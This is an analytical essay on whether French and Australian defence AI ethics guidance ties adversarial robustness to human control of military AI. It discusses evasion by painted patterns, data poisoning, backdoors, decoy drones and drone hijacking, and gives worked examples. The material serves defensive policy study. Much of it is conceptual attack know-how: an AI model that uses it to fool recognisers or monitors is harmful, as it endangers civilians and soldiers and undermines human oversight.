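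Guideline G10 connects results to human control and is the opinion's clearest route from a bad result to a restriction on use. Under it, people who write doctrine for a weapon should specify its "conditions and limits of use" on the basis of performance criteria and ethical considerations. If the recogniser fails on striped trucks, doctrine could forbid its use where the enemy has such trucks, or where buses share the road. The guideline sets no threshold and doesn't mention an enemy.

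Two other provisions would help keep such limits current. Paragraph 125 calls for regular reviews of doctrine, and under guideline G14, lessons from operations should reach operational, technical and legal authorities. A unit's report of new camouflage could therefore prompt a change. Any change to a SALIA's field of employment must also go through a regulated process (G18), though it is unclear whether the same mission against newly painted trucks would count as a change.

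The committee also wanted France to keep national control over the design, production and maintenance of critical functions (G19), citing strategic autonomy. National control would also make supply-chain tampering harder, unless French suppliers started with a pre-trained model from abroad.

### Legal review during a weapon's life

The international duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The committee explained in paragraph 128 that France can conduct this review while preparing, producing or using a weapon. A weapon already in use needs a new review if work on obsolete parts, or innovations in the weapon or its doctrine, change its functions enough to cast doubt on the earlier legal opinion.

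This trigger depends on changes that France makes, so an enemy's new paint would not obviously prompt a review. The UK government's reply to the Lords has the same gap. If engineers retrain the recogniser to cope with the paint, that update might require a review, even if the paint itself did not.

The committee recommended a full review whenever designers give a lethal weapon decision-making autonomy, especially in identification, classification and opening fire. It also asked for review methods suited to these weapons (G15). Annex 5 lists questions that project teams should ask, including how reliable and resilient each automated function is, how late the command can cancel an action, and what the weapon must do if it is uncertain about a target or collateral damage. These questions are useful for assessing a manipulated system, although the last helps only if the software registers its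 uncertainty.

### What the ministry accepted

When the opinion came out, the ministry agreed with rejecting SALA, which was already government policy. In a statement reported by the French technology site ActuIA, it condemned any desire to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. It described them as systems that can change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework initially set, which is very close to the committee's definition. The ministry did not endorse the conditions on SALIA at that point. It promised to study the opinion carefully, and the minister was to comment after her departments had done so.

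The distinction later became part of France's diplomatic position. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, France argued that fully autonomous lethal weapons would be contrary to the principle of sufficient human control. It said that partially autonomous systems could be kept under that control through "appropriate policies and measures" throughout their life. It also reused the committee's examples of low-level functions: holding altitude, observation and camouflage. The submission shows that the government adopted the two categories, but it is much weaker evidence that weapons teams must follow the committee's guidelines on testing, limits of use or retaking control.

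## France's opinion on military uses of AI

In January 2025, France's Defence Ethics Committee delivered a broader opinion on AI, *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. This time it defined robustness, and the definition covered enemy attack. The committee wanted the forces to train soldiers to notice when an AI function is corrupted and take over from it. It also expected commanders to automate more tasks under the heaviest attacks, when soldiers have the least time to notice a corrupted function. To do both, the forces need to know beforehand how a system behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it, but the committee did not make the degree of automation depend on the results of attack tests.

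### Date and scope

The published opinion is undated. Bernard Pêcheur, the committee's president, told members of parliament at a hearing on 17 December 2025 that the committee had submitted it the previous January (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2025). Like the committee's 2021 opinion on lethal weapons, it advises the ministry but does not bind it.

The opinion contains nine principles and 12 recommendations. The committee stressed that military AI covers far more than autonomous weapons (paragraph 39) and listed 11 kinds of use, from training pilots to drafting staff papers (paragraph 31). Unlike the 2021 opinion, this one covers the vehicle recogniser even when the software only helps people decide. Some of the listed uses go beyond assistance. The committee wrote of help with targeting "or even targeting" (*voire le ciblage*), and phrased decisions in planning and combat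 the same way.

One of its examples, DeMAIA, does much the same job as the recogniser. The crew of a Griffon armoured vehicle find it hard to follow the images from its six cameras, so DeMAIA searches the images and draws a red rectangle around equipment or people up to three kilometres away. Another system, Oreille d'or ("golden ear", the French term for a specialist sonar listener), sorts large amounts of acoustic data so that its operators can concentrate on the most useful signals. Both systems reduce how much people have to examine, which gives an enemy an opportunity. If paint stops DeMAIA from drawing a rectangle around a truck, the crew are less likely to look at that part of the picture.

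### Robustness, with the enemy included

Paragraph 47 lists robustness, transparency and conformity (results that match the system's purpose) as the three criteria for dependability. Robustness is how reliably and accurately a system does what it should when it faces unexpected demands, data unlike its training data, or a failure. The committee gave enemy attack as an example of an unexpected demand. It also asked whether a failing system switches to degraded modes and whether it recovers its abilities.

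Dazzle paint fits this definition both as an enemy attack and as unfamiliar data, so handling it is plainly part of the engineers' work. This is less clear under JSP 936.

The questions about degraded modes deal with what happens after an attack succeeds, when the crew may have more to do, as with the fallback modes in JSP 936. Recommendation 5 partly covers this extra workload by calling for ergonomic studies of how people use AI in real operations, including in degraded conditions. Such a study could measure how long a crew takes to identify vehicles without the recogniser.

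Attack tests follow fairly naturally from the committee's advice, though it did not explicitly call for them. Under principle 7, teams should test, verify and validate each system for defined uses. If dependability includes robustness, and robustness includes resistance to enemy attack, then testing on clean images alone is incomplete. Paragraph 33 also supports attack tests. In it, the committee opposed prohibiting lines of research in advance, because French forces need to know what devices an enemy could use, even those France would reject on ethical grounds. Designing patterns to defeat a French recogniser would be this kind of research.

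Recommendation 2 calls for requirements proportionate to the benefits sought and the risks to avoid, but sets no pass mark. Under Principle 7, teams should also consider repeating their checks as systems and their uses change, at a frequency suited to the stakes. Principle 7 does not mention changes in the enemy's methods, and neither do the 2021 opinion's triggers for legal review, which paragraph 43 repeats. A team could still argue that the stakes justify retesting whenever the enemy changes its methods, for example by repainting its trucks.

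### Polluted, unavailable and stolen data

Paragraph 49 covers threats to data before and during a system's use. Someone may pollute the data, deliberately or by accident, and distort what the system learns. Data may become unavailable, which matters if a system needs it for comparison, as sonar software might need a library of ship noises. Someone may also steal sensitive data or results. The committee treated theft as a loss of secrets, but stolen training data can also help an enemy manipulate a system, by making it easier to build the substitute models that attackers use to develop their patterns.

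The usual categories of information security (integrity, availability and confidentiality) suit data poisoning better than evasion, because evasion can be done without accessing or changing any file. The 2025 opinion therefore covers evasion in its paragraph on robustness and poisoning in its passage on cybersecurity.

In paragraph 50, the committee noted existing technical recommendations, which include choosing technology suited to each use and adopting countermeasures such as watermarking, cryptography and specific training for models. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help an owner trace or authenticate data or a model, and a cryptographic signature can show that a file has not changed since its owner signed it. Neither would expose the staged decoys described earlier, because the pictures of them are genuine. Specific training may refer to methods such as adversarial training.

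Recommendation 4, which follows directly, is that the training that accompanies new AI systems should make people aware of information-security risks. It requires none of the measures above. The committee didn't explain this choice, but it probably addressed the people who would use the systems because it advises on ethics and regarded the technical advice as already available. Awareness helps against some attacks. For example, a soldier who refuses to load data from an unknown source may prevent a poisoning attempt. But awareness wouldn't help the soldier judge whether stripes can hide a truck from the recogniser.

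Recommendation 3 offers stronger protection against poisoning. In it, the committee calls for training and test data that the armed forces control, at the level of national sovereignty they want, and accepts that this will be expensive. Paragraph 48 limits the advice to tools that must be highly reliable. The committee also wants to preserve interoperability with allies as far as possible, but data shared by an ally may contain pollution that French staff would find hard to trace.

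The opinion describes the ability to retrain a system on real, labelled data as crucial (paragraph 71). Retraining could also add pictures of staged decoys to the training data. Recommendation 10 is that the people who label data should have clearly defined responsibilities. These could include checking who controlled the scene in a picture, though the committee didn't specify this.

### The 2022 opinion on digital tools

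Three years earlier, the Comité d’éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l’environnement numérique des combattants* (2022) had examined soldiers' dependence on digital equipment, including their own phones. It explains more fully how an attack on a system can affect a human decision. According to paragraph 40, an attacker could alter a system to influence how people understand a situation and so change their decisions, including their choice of targets. Paragraph 41 lists deception of the system, poisoned data and backdoors. It also lists pressure on soldiers through their personal devices, so an enemy might target the operator and the recogniser at the same time.

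The most useful recommendation is R5. When a system enters operational service, those responsible must accept or deal with the risk that flaws in security or sovereignty will impair people's judgement and decisions. If a trial showed that a hacker could stop the recogniser from showing trucks to its crew, someone would have to fix the flaw or knowingly accept it. R5 doesn't require them to involve more people, and it may not cover paint used to fool the recogniser, because that involves no flaw in computer security. But unlike recommendation 4 of the 2025 opinion, it requires a decision before the system enters service.

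The committee was also worried about dependence on digital tools. It wrote in paragraph 38 that being able to decide without the usual tools is an operational and ethical requirement, and in R2 it called for training in degraded digital conditions. In paragraph 45 it warned, as the 2021 opinion did, that people may become unwilling to take over from a machine. They may also lose confidence that they can handle a complex situation. Crews therefore need to practise working manually to keep that fallback available, since after a year of relying on red rectangles they may have become slow at searching the images themselves.

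Two other recommendations concern people and machines together. R7 calls for a defined level of assurance for the "human + machine" system. An evaluation of that system could measure how many enemy-induced errors get past both the recogniser and its operator. R8 tells the command to assess how much human error it will accept when soldiers' judgement contradicts the machine. This matters because soldiers who override a deceived recogniser will sometimes also override a correct one. If a unit teaches its crews to distrust the recogniser, they will probably also reject more correct identifications.

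### Noticing corruption and taking over

The 2025 opinion responds to these concerns with two recommendations on training. Recommendation 7 says soldiers should learn above all to detect that an AI function is "degraded, polluted or insufficient" and that they need to take back control. Recommendation 8 says they should keep practising the basic skills of their trade so that they can fight in a degraded mode or without AI. Paragraph 68 calls doubt about a machine's results legitimate, and paragraph 69 advises a leader who is not completely sure to make further checks when possible.

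Recommendation 7 directly links manipulation to human control by having a person take over when the AI is polluted. This depends on what a soldier notices during an operation, so a trial showing in advance that the recogniser missed most striped trucks would not by itself change anyone's role.

An error of omission, such as a missing red rectangle, is difficult to notice. The crew would have to see the truck another way, for instance through an optical sight, and then realise that DeMAIA had not marked it.

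Results from attack tests would help soldiers learn what to look for. Under Recommendation 7, soldiers should understand a system's "transparency documents". According to paragraph 47, these cover the system's purpose, methods, training and test data, responsibilities for its design and use, and an assessment of the consequences of using it. The list does not include attack test results, so a crew could study all the documents and still not learn that bold stripes defeat the recogniser, unless someone had included this under consequences.

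The committee also wanted people to record errors from tests and operations, along with their context and type (paragraph 70). In Recommendation 11, it asked only that operators learn why such feedback matters. The recommendation doesn't specify who should receive the record or what they should do with it.

### More automation under attack

In paragraphs 56 to 58 of the 2025 opinion, the committee wrote that the operational environment and the intensity of a conflict affect how much the command automates and delegates. It said the forces must be able to automate tasks in complex or rushed situations, such as saturation attacks, an enemy's use of automated systems or high-intensity combat, because they might otherwise lack the speed and mass they need. Recommendation 6 therefore calls for technology that lets commanders and their delegates vary the automation of certain functions.

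In a saturating attack, defenders face more threats than they can handle one at a time. The 2022 opinion gives the example of a swarm of small armed drones attacking a strategic position. The argument for automation is strong in such cases, for much the same reason as in the UK's example of hypersonic missiles.

Recommendation 6 resembles the "dial for human involvement" suggested to the British ethics panel, and a commander could use it to increase or reduce automation. The surrounding paragraphs give only reasons to increase it and don't mention evidence of manipulation as a reason to reduce it.

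The two sets of advice are usually compatible. Soldiers would take over when the AI was corrupted, and commanders would automate when events moved too fast for people. The advice is hard to reconcile when a single attack creates both conditions. The committee had already noted in 2022 that saturation attacks can also exploit software flaws. An enemy who knew that the defenders would automate against a swarm would have good reason to include decoys meant to mislead their recogniser.

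The best response depends on the deception. Suppose, for example, that 60 drones approach a base over three minutes, 20 of them armed and 40 of them decoys. The base has 30 interceptors that never miss. An operator needs 15 seconds to identify a drone correctly and approve a shot, and so has time for 12 drones, of which four are armed on average.

| Arrangement | Armed drones that get through, on average |
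|---|---|
| Automatic defence that identifies the drones correctly | 0 |
| Automatic defence that mistakes every decoy for an armed drone | 10 |
| Automatic defence that confuses armed drones with decoys and decoys with armed drones | 20 |
| Operator who approves every shot | 16 |

In the second row, the deceived defence fires 30 interceptors at random among 60 apparent threats and hits 10 armed drones, which is still better than the operator does. Taking over is better only in the third row, where the defence fires every interceptor at a decoy. Recommendation 7 allows for this, because soldiers must recognise both that the function is corrupted and that they need to take over. But the operator would have only three minutes to work out which kind of deception was happening, while drones were arriving.

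Recommendation 6 applies to each function separately, so it permits another response. The crew could switch off identification but keep automatic aiming and firing, and let the defence shoot at anything in a closed sector. On the same figures, 10 armed drones would get through, as in the second row. Firing this way would be acceptable only where no friendly or civilian aircraft could be present. In 2021 the Comité d'éthique de la défense distinguished low-level automatic functions from critical ones that involve decisions. Recommendation 6 doesn't specify which kind commanders may automate further under attack.

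### The missing link to robustness

The committee came closest to reconciling its advice in paragraph 57. When leaders must decide quickly under great tension, a decision aid should be "robust enough" to offer reliable "reflex solutions" to someone who is mentally overloaded. If robustness has the meaning given in paragraph 47, it includes resistance to enemy attack, so a recogniser that had failed its attack tests would not qualify, even when the leader was overloaded.

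The "robust enough" condition could become binding if the ministry adopted it as a rule and set a pass mark for specified attack tests, which a system would have to meet before overloaded people relied on its suggestions. As written, the condition gives no measure of robustness and applies only to tools that suggest decisions to leaders. Paragraph 58, on tasks that machines carry out automatically, does not repeat it, although those tasks may leave a person even less chance to catch an error.

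Paragraph 52 is where such a link would most naturally belong. It discusses how to determine the human control that is "necessary and sufficient" without restricting a system so much that its benefits disappear. It lists three groups of factors:

- human factors, such as fatigue, stress and competence
- technical factors, such as transparency and help with validating results
- contextual factors, such as how complex the environment is and how fast it changes

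The list includes transparency but not robustness, although both are among the three criteria in paragraph 47. The contextual factors don't mention the enemy either. The technical factors end with "etc.", so an analyst could add robustness without contradicting the committee. But an analyst who considered only the listed factors could assign the same human supervision to a recogniser easily fooled by paint as to one that resisted every attack tried.

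Paragraph 53 calls for this analysis to be based on detailed experiments and evaluations. If some of these tested the system against an enemy, their findings on robustness could affect the human role even if the list stayed the same. In the example of the base, the defenders could test how the recogniser responds to decoys, then decide in advance which functions to automate during a swarm attack and when to switch identification off. The commander could then follow a tested plan instead of trying to diagnose the software during an attack.

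At the December 2025 Assemblée nationale hearing, José Gonzalez, a Rassemblement National member of parliament, asked Pêcheur how responsibility could work if a soldier has no time to doubt or check what an AI dictates, and whether the committee had identified cognitive red lines. Pêcheur replied that AI support will not always work, because the adversary will try to hinder it, so operators must be able to act in degraded mode. He added that human responsibility can't consist simply of a "red button", since operations would sometimes move too fast for anyone to press it. He said the technology must stay strictly subordinate to the command's assessment and never exceed the limits set for it, and people must report what they decide.

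Pêcheur's answer puts most of the control before the attack, when commanders set the limits. That is realistic for a three-minute swarm attack, but it leaves much of the problem of deception unsolved. A defensive system can mistake a decoy for an armed drone, or a rescue helicopter for an attacker, while staying within every limit on time and place. A report made afterwards may help the next crew, but it can't prevent the shot. Pêcheur did not identify any cognitive red line.

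### The ministry's work since then

Much of the ministry's published work on manipulation since the opinion has been technical. On 30 April 2025 it awarded prizes in a competition on securing AI, which more than ten companies and laboratories had entered (ministère des Armées, *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). One winner, Prism Eval, built a tool that attacks large language models to see whether they produce dangerous content or reveal sensitive information.

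The other winner, the research institute CEA-List, combined two tools for systems such as image classifiers. PyRAT formally verifies a neural network and gives mathematical guarantees against changes too small to see. PARTICUL learns which parts recur in a set of data and gives new data a confidence score, which helps against more visible changes such as patches. PARTICUL could also help crews follow recommendation 7, because a low score could warn them to look for themselves if a striped truck lacked the recurring parts. The ministry's announcement doesn't mention what users should do when the score is low, and the tool would need testing against patterns designed to keep the score high.

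AMIAD, the defence AI agency that the ministry created in May 2024, may set rules on how much testing is enough, which paragraph 57 does not specify. According to the ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l’action sur l’IA*, the agency's objectives include designing policies on performance evaluation, security and reliability, particularly for weapon systems and accelerated decision-making. The committee wanted reliable "reflex solutions" in these same cases, so the agency would be well placed to set the rules.

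In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. The ministry must control and protect it fully, from design to operational deployment, according to a statement republished in AASSDN's *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). This resembles the committee's advice on controlled, sovereign data and could make supply-chain tampering harder, but it does less to protect against attacks that only alter what a camera sees.

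France may need more specific rules soon. Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l’ère de l’IA de défense* reports that the Pendragon project is due to give the army a force of robots coordinated by a collective AI by 2027. Pêcheur told the hearing that the ethics committee's next opinion would cover high-intensity engagements, where the committee expects commanders to automate most. That opinion could require systems to pass attack tests before they are automated further.

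## Australia's Method for Ethical AI in Defence

Australia's *Method for Ethical AI in Defence* records what experts at one workshop thought developers should consider, and adds three planning tools. The experts raised most kinds of enemy manipulation, including images made to fool a classifier, and saw value in testing AI against an enemy. But none of the tools requires a team to run such a test, or to give people more control over a system that fails one. The *Method* links robustness to human control most clearly in a single sentence about full autonomy, and the tools do not repeat that point.

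### The workshop and the status of its report

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which Defence published on 16 February 2021, sets out the results of a workshop held in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. Three organisations ran the workshop: Plan Jericho, a Royal Australian Air Force programme; the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the defence department's research organisation; and a research centre for trusted autonomous systems. Its 104 participants came from 45 organisations, including universities, the arms makers BAE Systems and Thales, and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

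Participants could use an online platform to propose "hypotheses" about what military AI ought or ought not to do, attach evidence and vote. Only 56 of the 104 used it, and they added 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, which ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed papers. The organisers kept a hypothesis if its evidence scored high enough for weight, more than 80% of voters agreed with it, and it had more than two pieces of evidence and more than 11 contributors. After consulting defence officials and comparing the results with existing ethical frameworks, they arrived at 20 topics.

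A topic's inclusion therefore shows that a small group of informed people agreed it mattered, not that anyone had tested the advice. An omission doesn't mean that the participants rejected an idea, since Devitt and colleagues called the data patchy and noted that people had little time to contribute. Devitt declared that she was chief executive of the company behind the platform.

In its announcement, the Department of Defence (2021) described the findings as support for the "potential development" of policy, doctrine, research and project management. Devitt and colleagues wrote that the report was not an official position, and much of the report describes what participants "felt" or "suggested". An Australian team could therefore ignore a topic without breaking a rule, whereas British ministry staff must follow JSP 936.

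### The five facets

The 20 topics fall under five broad questions, or "facets":

- Responsibility concerns who answers for decisions that people make with AI, and what commanders need to know about it.
- Governance concerns how people control AI, including how well it works, how it fits with its operators and how it recovers from trouble.
- Trust concerns whether people have good reason to rely on a system and on the organisations that built it.
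- Law concerns how people can use AI lawfully, especially around protected symbols and surrender.
- Traceability concerns the records that people need in order to explain and review a decision.

On governance, Devitt and colleagues quoted General Angus Campbell, then chief of the defence force, as saying that human discretion was important at some point, but that the point "will vary". This is close to the UK's idea of context-appropriate human involvement. An enemy's ability to fool a system would be a sensible reason to move the point, but Campbell did not say in the quoted remark what should move it.

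### Enemy attacks among the 20 topics

In discussing supply chains, participants noted that AI from insecure sources "can contain backdoors or be vulnerable to hacking". They suggested better records of origin, which Devitt and colleagues compared to the certification history that should accompany a work of art when it is bought. They also considered using AI to check the origins of suppliers' components and request further authentication if the records had gaps. Such checks would help against a model of unknown origin but would do little against the staged decoys described earlier.

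The misuse and risks topic covers corrupted training data. Devitt and colleagues wrote that "dirty data" offers "a method to produce unintended behaviours", and cited Norman, an MIT project that showed how data could produce a "psychopathic" AI. Participants suggested finding ways to identify when data had harmed a system's behaviour, and countermeasures to correct it. This goes further than checking where data came from, because it concerns what the model has learned. The report doesn't describe a method for doing this, and a backdoor is much harder to find than Norman's obviously disturbing output.

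The same topic has the longest discussion of cyber attack. Devitt and colleagues called attacks that change a system's behaviour "a significant threat to trust in autonomy". They wrote that systems must be resilient or able to defend themselves, including by protecting their communications. They gave two examples: in 2009 insurgents reportedly intercepted a Predator drone's unencrypted video with software that cost $26, and in 2011, according to the report, Iran took control of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and landed it. Neither attack depended on a weakness in machine learning. The attacks also call for different responses, since encryption could protect the video, while the operators of a hijacked drone might need a second way to regain control.

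Devitt and colleagues discussed evasion attacks under the topic of test and evaluation, describing images or interference aimed at the classification algorithm rather than the operator. This description fits dazzle paint well. Participants pointed out "the value of testing and evaluating AI under significant adversarial scenarios". They also suggested repeating tests throughout design and use, and thought AI might need more rigorous testing than other technology because its indirect effects are harder to foresee.

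The *Method* endorses attack tests more clearly than either French opinion does, but it sets no minimum effort or pass mark. It explains that complete testing is impossible because engineers cannot list every condition a system might meet and the right response to each. Suppose testers wanted to try every combination of 10 vehicle types, eight kinds of lighting, six altitudes, 20 viewing angles and 50 enemy patterns. They would need 480,000 trials, even without varying the weather or background. The *Method* leaves each project to choose which small share of these to run.

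Devitt and colleagues also wrote that developers should think seriously about when to withhold documentation and code, because people who want to build malicious AI need access to models, weights and data. Such secrecy would slow down attackers, except those who can build a substitute model and transfer the attack to the real one, as Vassilev and colleagues described.

The most direct warning about deception is in the law facet. Participants proposed that AI could recognise protected symbols, such as a red cross, and signs of surrender to prevent mistaken attacks. Devitt and colleagues noted that some fighters misuse those symbols, for instance by using ambulances as bombs. They wrote that disguising an ordinary object as a protected one to fool an AI would be perfidy, a form of treachery that the law of war forbids. Any system for recognising symbols must therefore operate in an information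 environment that "anticipates deception, disinformation and misinformation". The legal prohibition does not protect the system from an enemy who breaks the law, and the passage doesn't explain how an operator should tell a false cross from a real one.

In the governance facet, resilience means foreseeing, containing and recovering from anomalies. Participants considered using AI to detect anomalies in other AI, particularly in systems at risk of cyber attack. One form of machine learning would look for expected problems and another for uncommon patterns, then "probabilistic reasoning" would determine how and when to reconfigure the system. This could be useful against an intrusion that spreads in seconds. But the process has no stated role for people, so if an enemy imitated an anomaly, the software might reconfigure a healthy system without human approval.

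### When to rely on the machine

Several other topics concern the judgement of the people who use AI. On confidence, participants considered whether a system should report a confidence level with its advice. Devitt and colleagues distinguished confidence that an object belongs to a particular class from confidence that the right class is among those the model can recognise. They noted that a classifier's usual output gives only the first.

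The reason is mathematical. Many classifiers turn internal scores into percentages with a function called softmax. If *z* is the score for one class, its percentage is

e^*z* ÷ (the sum of e^*z* over all the classes the model knows).

The percentages always add up to 100, whatever is in the picture. Suppose a recogniser can only label objects as trucks, buses or cars, and gives a striped truck scores of 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 2.72, 7.39 and 1, so the recogniser reports a bus with 67% confidence, a truck with 24% and a car with 9%. The operator can't tell from these figures that the stripes were unlike anything in the training pictures.

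A better measure of unfamiliarity could help decide when a person should step in. Devitt and colleagues wrote that confidence levels are useful only if people have calibrated trust, meaning they understand when they can trust the AI and when they need to intervene. A team could require an operator to check every identification below a set confidence level. The *Method* doesn't propose such a rule, and its contributors were unsure what a figure such as 65% would mean to a user. An enemy could also design a pattern that caused the AI to make a mistake with high confidence, which the operator wouldn't have to check.

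The human factors topic explains why operators may miss such mistakes. People who start using a new technology tend to see it working reliably and don't learn its limits, so they are vulnerable when it fails in a new setting. Their skills may also decline. This supports showing operators the results of attack tests, although the topic doesn't mention enemies. The topic also includes the counterexample of defences that must react faster than a person can.

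The authority pathway topic covers AI that helps people make lawful decisions before firing. Devitt and colleagues discussed the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's computer showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder signal, but crew members recalled military signals and a descent. An AI that combined the evidence and showed the likelihood of each explanation might have changed the commander's mind.

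The example is persuasive because the computer's data were right. If an enemy were trying to deceive the crew, the same tool could make things worse. A hostile aircraft transmitting a civilian signal might mislead both the software and the commander into holding fire. Combining several sources helps only if the enemy has not corrupted enough of them to change the result, and the topic does not cover how to check for this.

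Robustness and human control are most directly connected in the scope topic, which is also under governance. Participants warned about both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. Devitt and colleagues wrote that, because of technical weaknesses, including brittleness, full autonomy is possible only with "very high levels of reliability and robustness, which we have not yet achieved". If robustness includes resistance to enemy manipulation, a system that a painted pattern can fool should not be fully autonomous.

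That would be a binding link if Defence adopted it as a rule and defined "very high", but it would cover only the step to full autonomy. A recogniser with an operator already has some human involvement, so a poor result in an attack test would not require its operator to do more. The same topic also includes a caution that a human who makes the final decision may not manage the risks of a complex system well enough, and that human intervention can be counterproductive when events move fast.

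An American framework that the organisers used for comparison has a more practical link to adversarial manipulation. Its "governable" principle requires that people or automated mechanisms be able to disengage deployed defence AI systems that show unintended behaviour. Devitt and colleagues reproduced this principle in an appendix, but chose not to recommend a single set of principles because existing ones could conflict.

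### The checklist

The workshop's organisers developed the three tools after participants agreed that projects needed a practical procedure. The tools were still under internal review when the report came out.

The checklist has six parts. A team describes the military context, the decisions the AI supports, how the AI works with its operators, and the ethical framework behind the project. The team must also use subject matter experts and suitable methods to verify and validate the system.

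Teams could mention an enemy in most of these answers. The part on operators includes "countermeasures to protect against potential misuse", and a footnote refers readers to the governance and trust topics, which contain most of the warnings about attack. A conscientious team would read those topics and discuss dazzle paint, but another team could describe only how the software prevents unauthorised use. The last part calls for validation that reduces risk but does not specify attack tests.

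The checklist doesn't specify who approves the answers or what happens if they are poor. The team could revise its account of how operators and AI work together after a robustness finding, or leave it unchanged.

### The ethical risk matrix

The matrix is a table in which a team records each project activity and the ethical issue it is meant to address. The other columns are for risk level, actions, timeline, intended outcome, people responsible and current status. A known problem is less likely to be forgotten with the matrix than with the checklist, because a named person has to deal with it by a stated date.

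The published example concerns unjust bias in an algorithm. The risk is "High", the action is to evaluate and reduce the bias over two quarters, and the work is half complete. The outcome is lower project risk, for example through more stakeholder support.

That outcome reveals a weakness in the matrix. The risk column covers the risk "to the project objectives" if nobody addresses the issue, not the risk to civilians, soldiers or the mission. These risks often go together, but they can differ. Suppose a project's objective is to demonstrate a recogniser at an exercise where no vehicle has dazzle paint. The paint would pose little risk to that objective, even if it would hide most enemy trucks in a war. British teams rate ethical risk by how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, which is more useful here.

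The matrix has no column for human control, for a test result or for the risk that remains after an action. A team could record a poor result in an attack test and list either extra supervision or retraining the model as the action. No rule requires that an unresolved "High" risk delay deployment or be referred to a more senior person.

### The Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan

The third tool, the LEAPP, is for larger programmes whose ethical risk is above "a certain threshold", which the *Method* doesn't specify. The contractor writes the LEAPP, and Defence uses it to follow the contractor's work, assess risks and prepare for the legal review of new weapons.

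The draft instructions are worded more strictly than the other tools. Under them, the contractor "shall" describe the environments in which the AI must function, the decisions it will make or support, and how it fits with human operators. The plan must set out countermeasures against misuse and identify the design milestones for legal and ethical tests. It must also explain how the contractor will monitor its subcontractors, which could expose problems in the supply chain.

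Two requirements could let a robustness finding change people's tasks and training. The plan must describe how legal and ethical analysis contributes to dividing functions between people, hardware and software, and explain how the contractor will base personnel and training requirements on that analysis. If an early trial showed that stripes hid trucks from a recogniser, the contractor could assign an operator to search the footage and specify the training. This would happen during design, when changing the operator's job is easier than after delivery.

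But most of the instructions only require the contractor to *describe* something. A contractor could describe a test programme that used no enemy patterns, or a division of work that ignored the trial. The milestone tests mainly cover how well people, training and equipment fit together, and the instructions don't mention attack. Devitt and colleagues treated hackers and corrupted data as part of misuse and risks, so a careful contractor might include them under countermeasures against misuse, but the draft should have made this explicit.

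The LEAPP's advantage over JSP 936 is that Defence could put it straight into a contract, whereas CSIS found that some of the British directive's duties had yet to become contract terms. But the draft LEAPP was only an example that Defence had not approved for official use. Its list of applicable documents still had a placeholder number for an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI".

### A trial on an imagined command system

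*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the *Method*. It examined a hypothetical, more advanced version of Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had developed together. At an exercise in 2018, one Allied IMPACT operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles, which would usually take roughly 68 people, at about four per vehicle.

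The case study was small, with one person working on it full time between November 2020 and February 2021. Devitt, the *Method*'s lead author, co-wrote it. The case study found the *Method* comprehensive and flexible but in need of definitions, more detailed instructions for the tools, and a way to decide which topics mattered most.

The case study has no ethical risk matrix, so no manipulation risk can be traced through one. Gaetjens and colleagues used a modified checklist, went through all 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios. Their most detailed scenario involving an enemy describes a cyber attack that breaks the command system while one operator is managing 30 vehicles. The table shows how much of a matrix entry their discussion of this risk would fill.

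| Matrix column | What the case study provides |
|---|---|
| Activity | Commanding many uncrewed vehicles with one operator |
| Ethical issue | Mainly resilience, effectiveness, scope, and misuse and risks |
| Risk to project objectives | No rating |
| Actions | General measures, such as separating components, adding alerts and building in redundancy |
| Timeline | None |
| Outcome | Poor mission results if the attack succeeds, but no target for improvement |
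| People responsible | None named; the scenario asks who would be accountable |
| Status | None |

The missing entries are understandable because the system was imagined and had no project team to assign, but they are the parts of the matrix that would make somebody act on the risk.

In the scenario, the operator loses the automatic routes and vehicle assignments and has to take over by hand after months without practice. Thirty vehicles would normally need about 120 people, so if 12 trained colleagues arrived quickly, they could properly crew only three. Engineers also struggle to repair the system because they lack information about components that allied countries built.

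A serious objection to using human control as a general fallback is that a rule requiring people to take over after an attack would be useless if the armed forces had saved money by removing those people. Gaetjens and colleagues recognised this problem and asked where the balance lay between using AI to multiply a force and leaving people unable to replace the AI. A useful answer would set a maximum number of vehicles per operator before deployment, based on how many the available staff could safely recover or send home.

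Another proposed feature of the imagined system would estimate an operator's mental workload from their voice and eye movements. When the workload was high, the system could take over more tasks and show less information. Gaetjens and colleagues described a training scenario in which it did this for a tired operator and then assigned vehicles badly. They did not connect the feature to enemy attacks, but an attack would probably raise an operator's workload. The system could then take over more tasks while the enemy was corrupting it, and hide details that might have exposed the corruption.

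### What the case study covers and omits

Gaetjens and colleagues considered how an enemy might get into the system through a captured vehicle, the network or the least secure ally. They warned that small changes to data or code could cause significant errors that almost nobody would notice. Among other defences, they suggested an alert triggered by a physical device that an attacker could not switch off through the software.

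They concluded that AI might make such a system more vulnerable, but that the system shared most of its weaknesses with other military systems. That is a fair conclusion about hacking, but their list of ways to attack doesn't include changing what a sensor sees, although the *Method* had described images designed to fool a classifier. Their section on testing doesn't mention adversarial scenarios either.

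Part of the reason may be that Allied IMPACT used little machine learning and a person watched its sensor feeds. In the imagined successor, software could do that work. Gaetjens and colleagues warned that poorly chosen training data might then cause the software to misclassify people or buildings, leading to the mistaken destruction of life and property. An enemy could deliberately cause the same errors with a pattern. A person might have recognised a painted truck, so the decision to replace them should depend on how the software performs against such patterns.

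Another scenario may involve deception by an enemy. A ground robot finds toys and children's books in a building, and the AI classifies the occupants as likely children. Soldiers nearby think the occupants are enemy fighters but aren't sure. Child seats are visible in a parked car, though someone may have planted it. The commander has little experience with AI, receives no confidence rating and trusts the machine. The occupants turn out to be fighters, and the soldiers suffer casualties.

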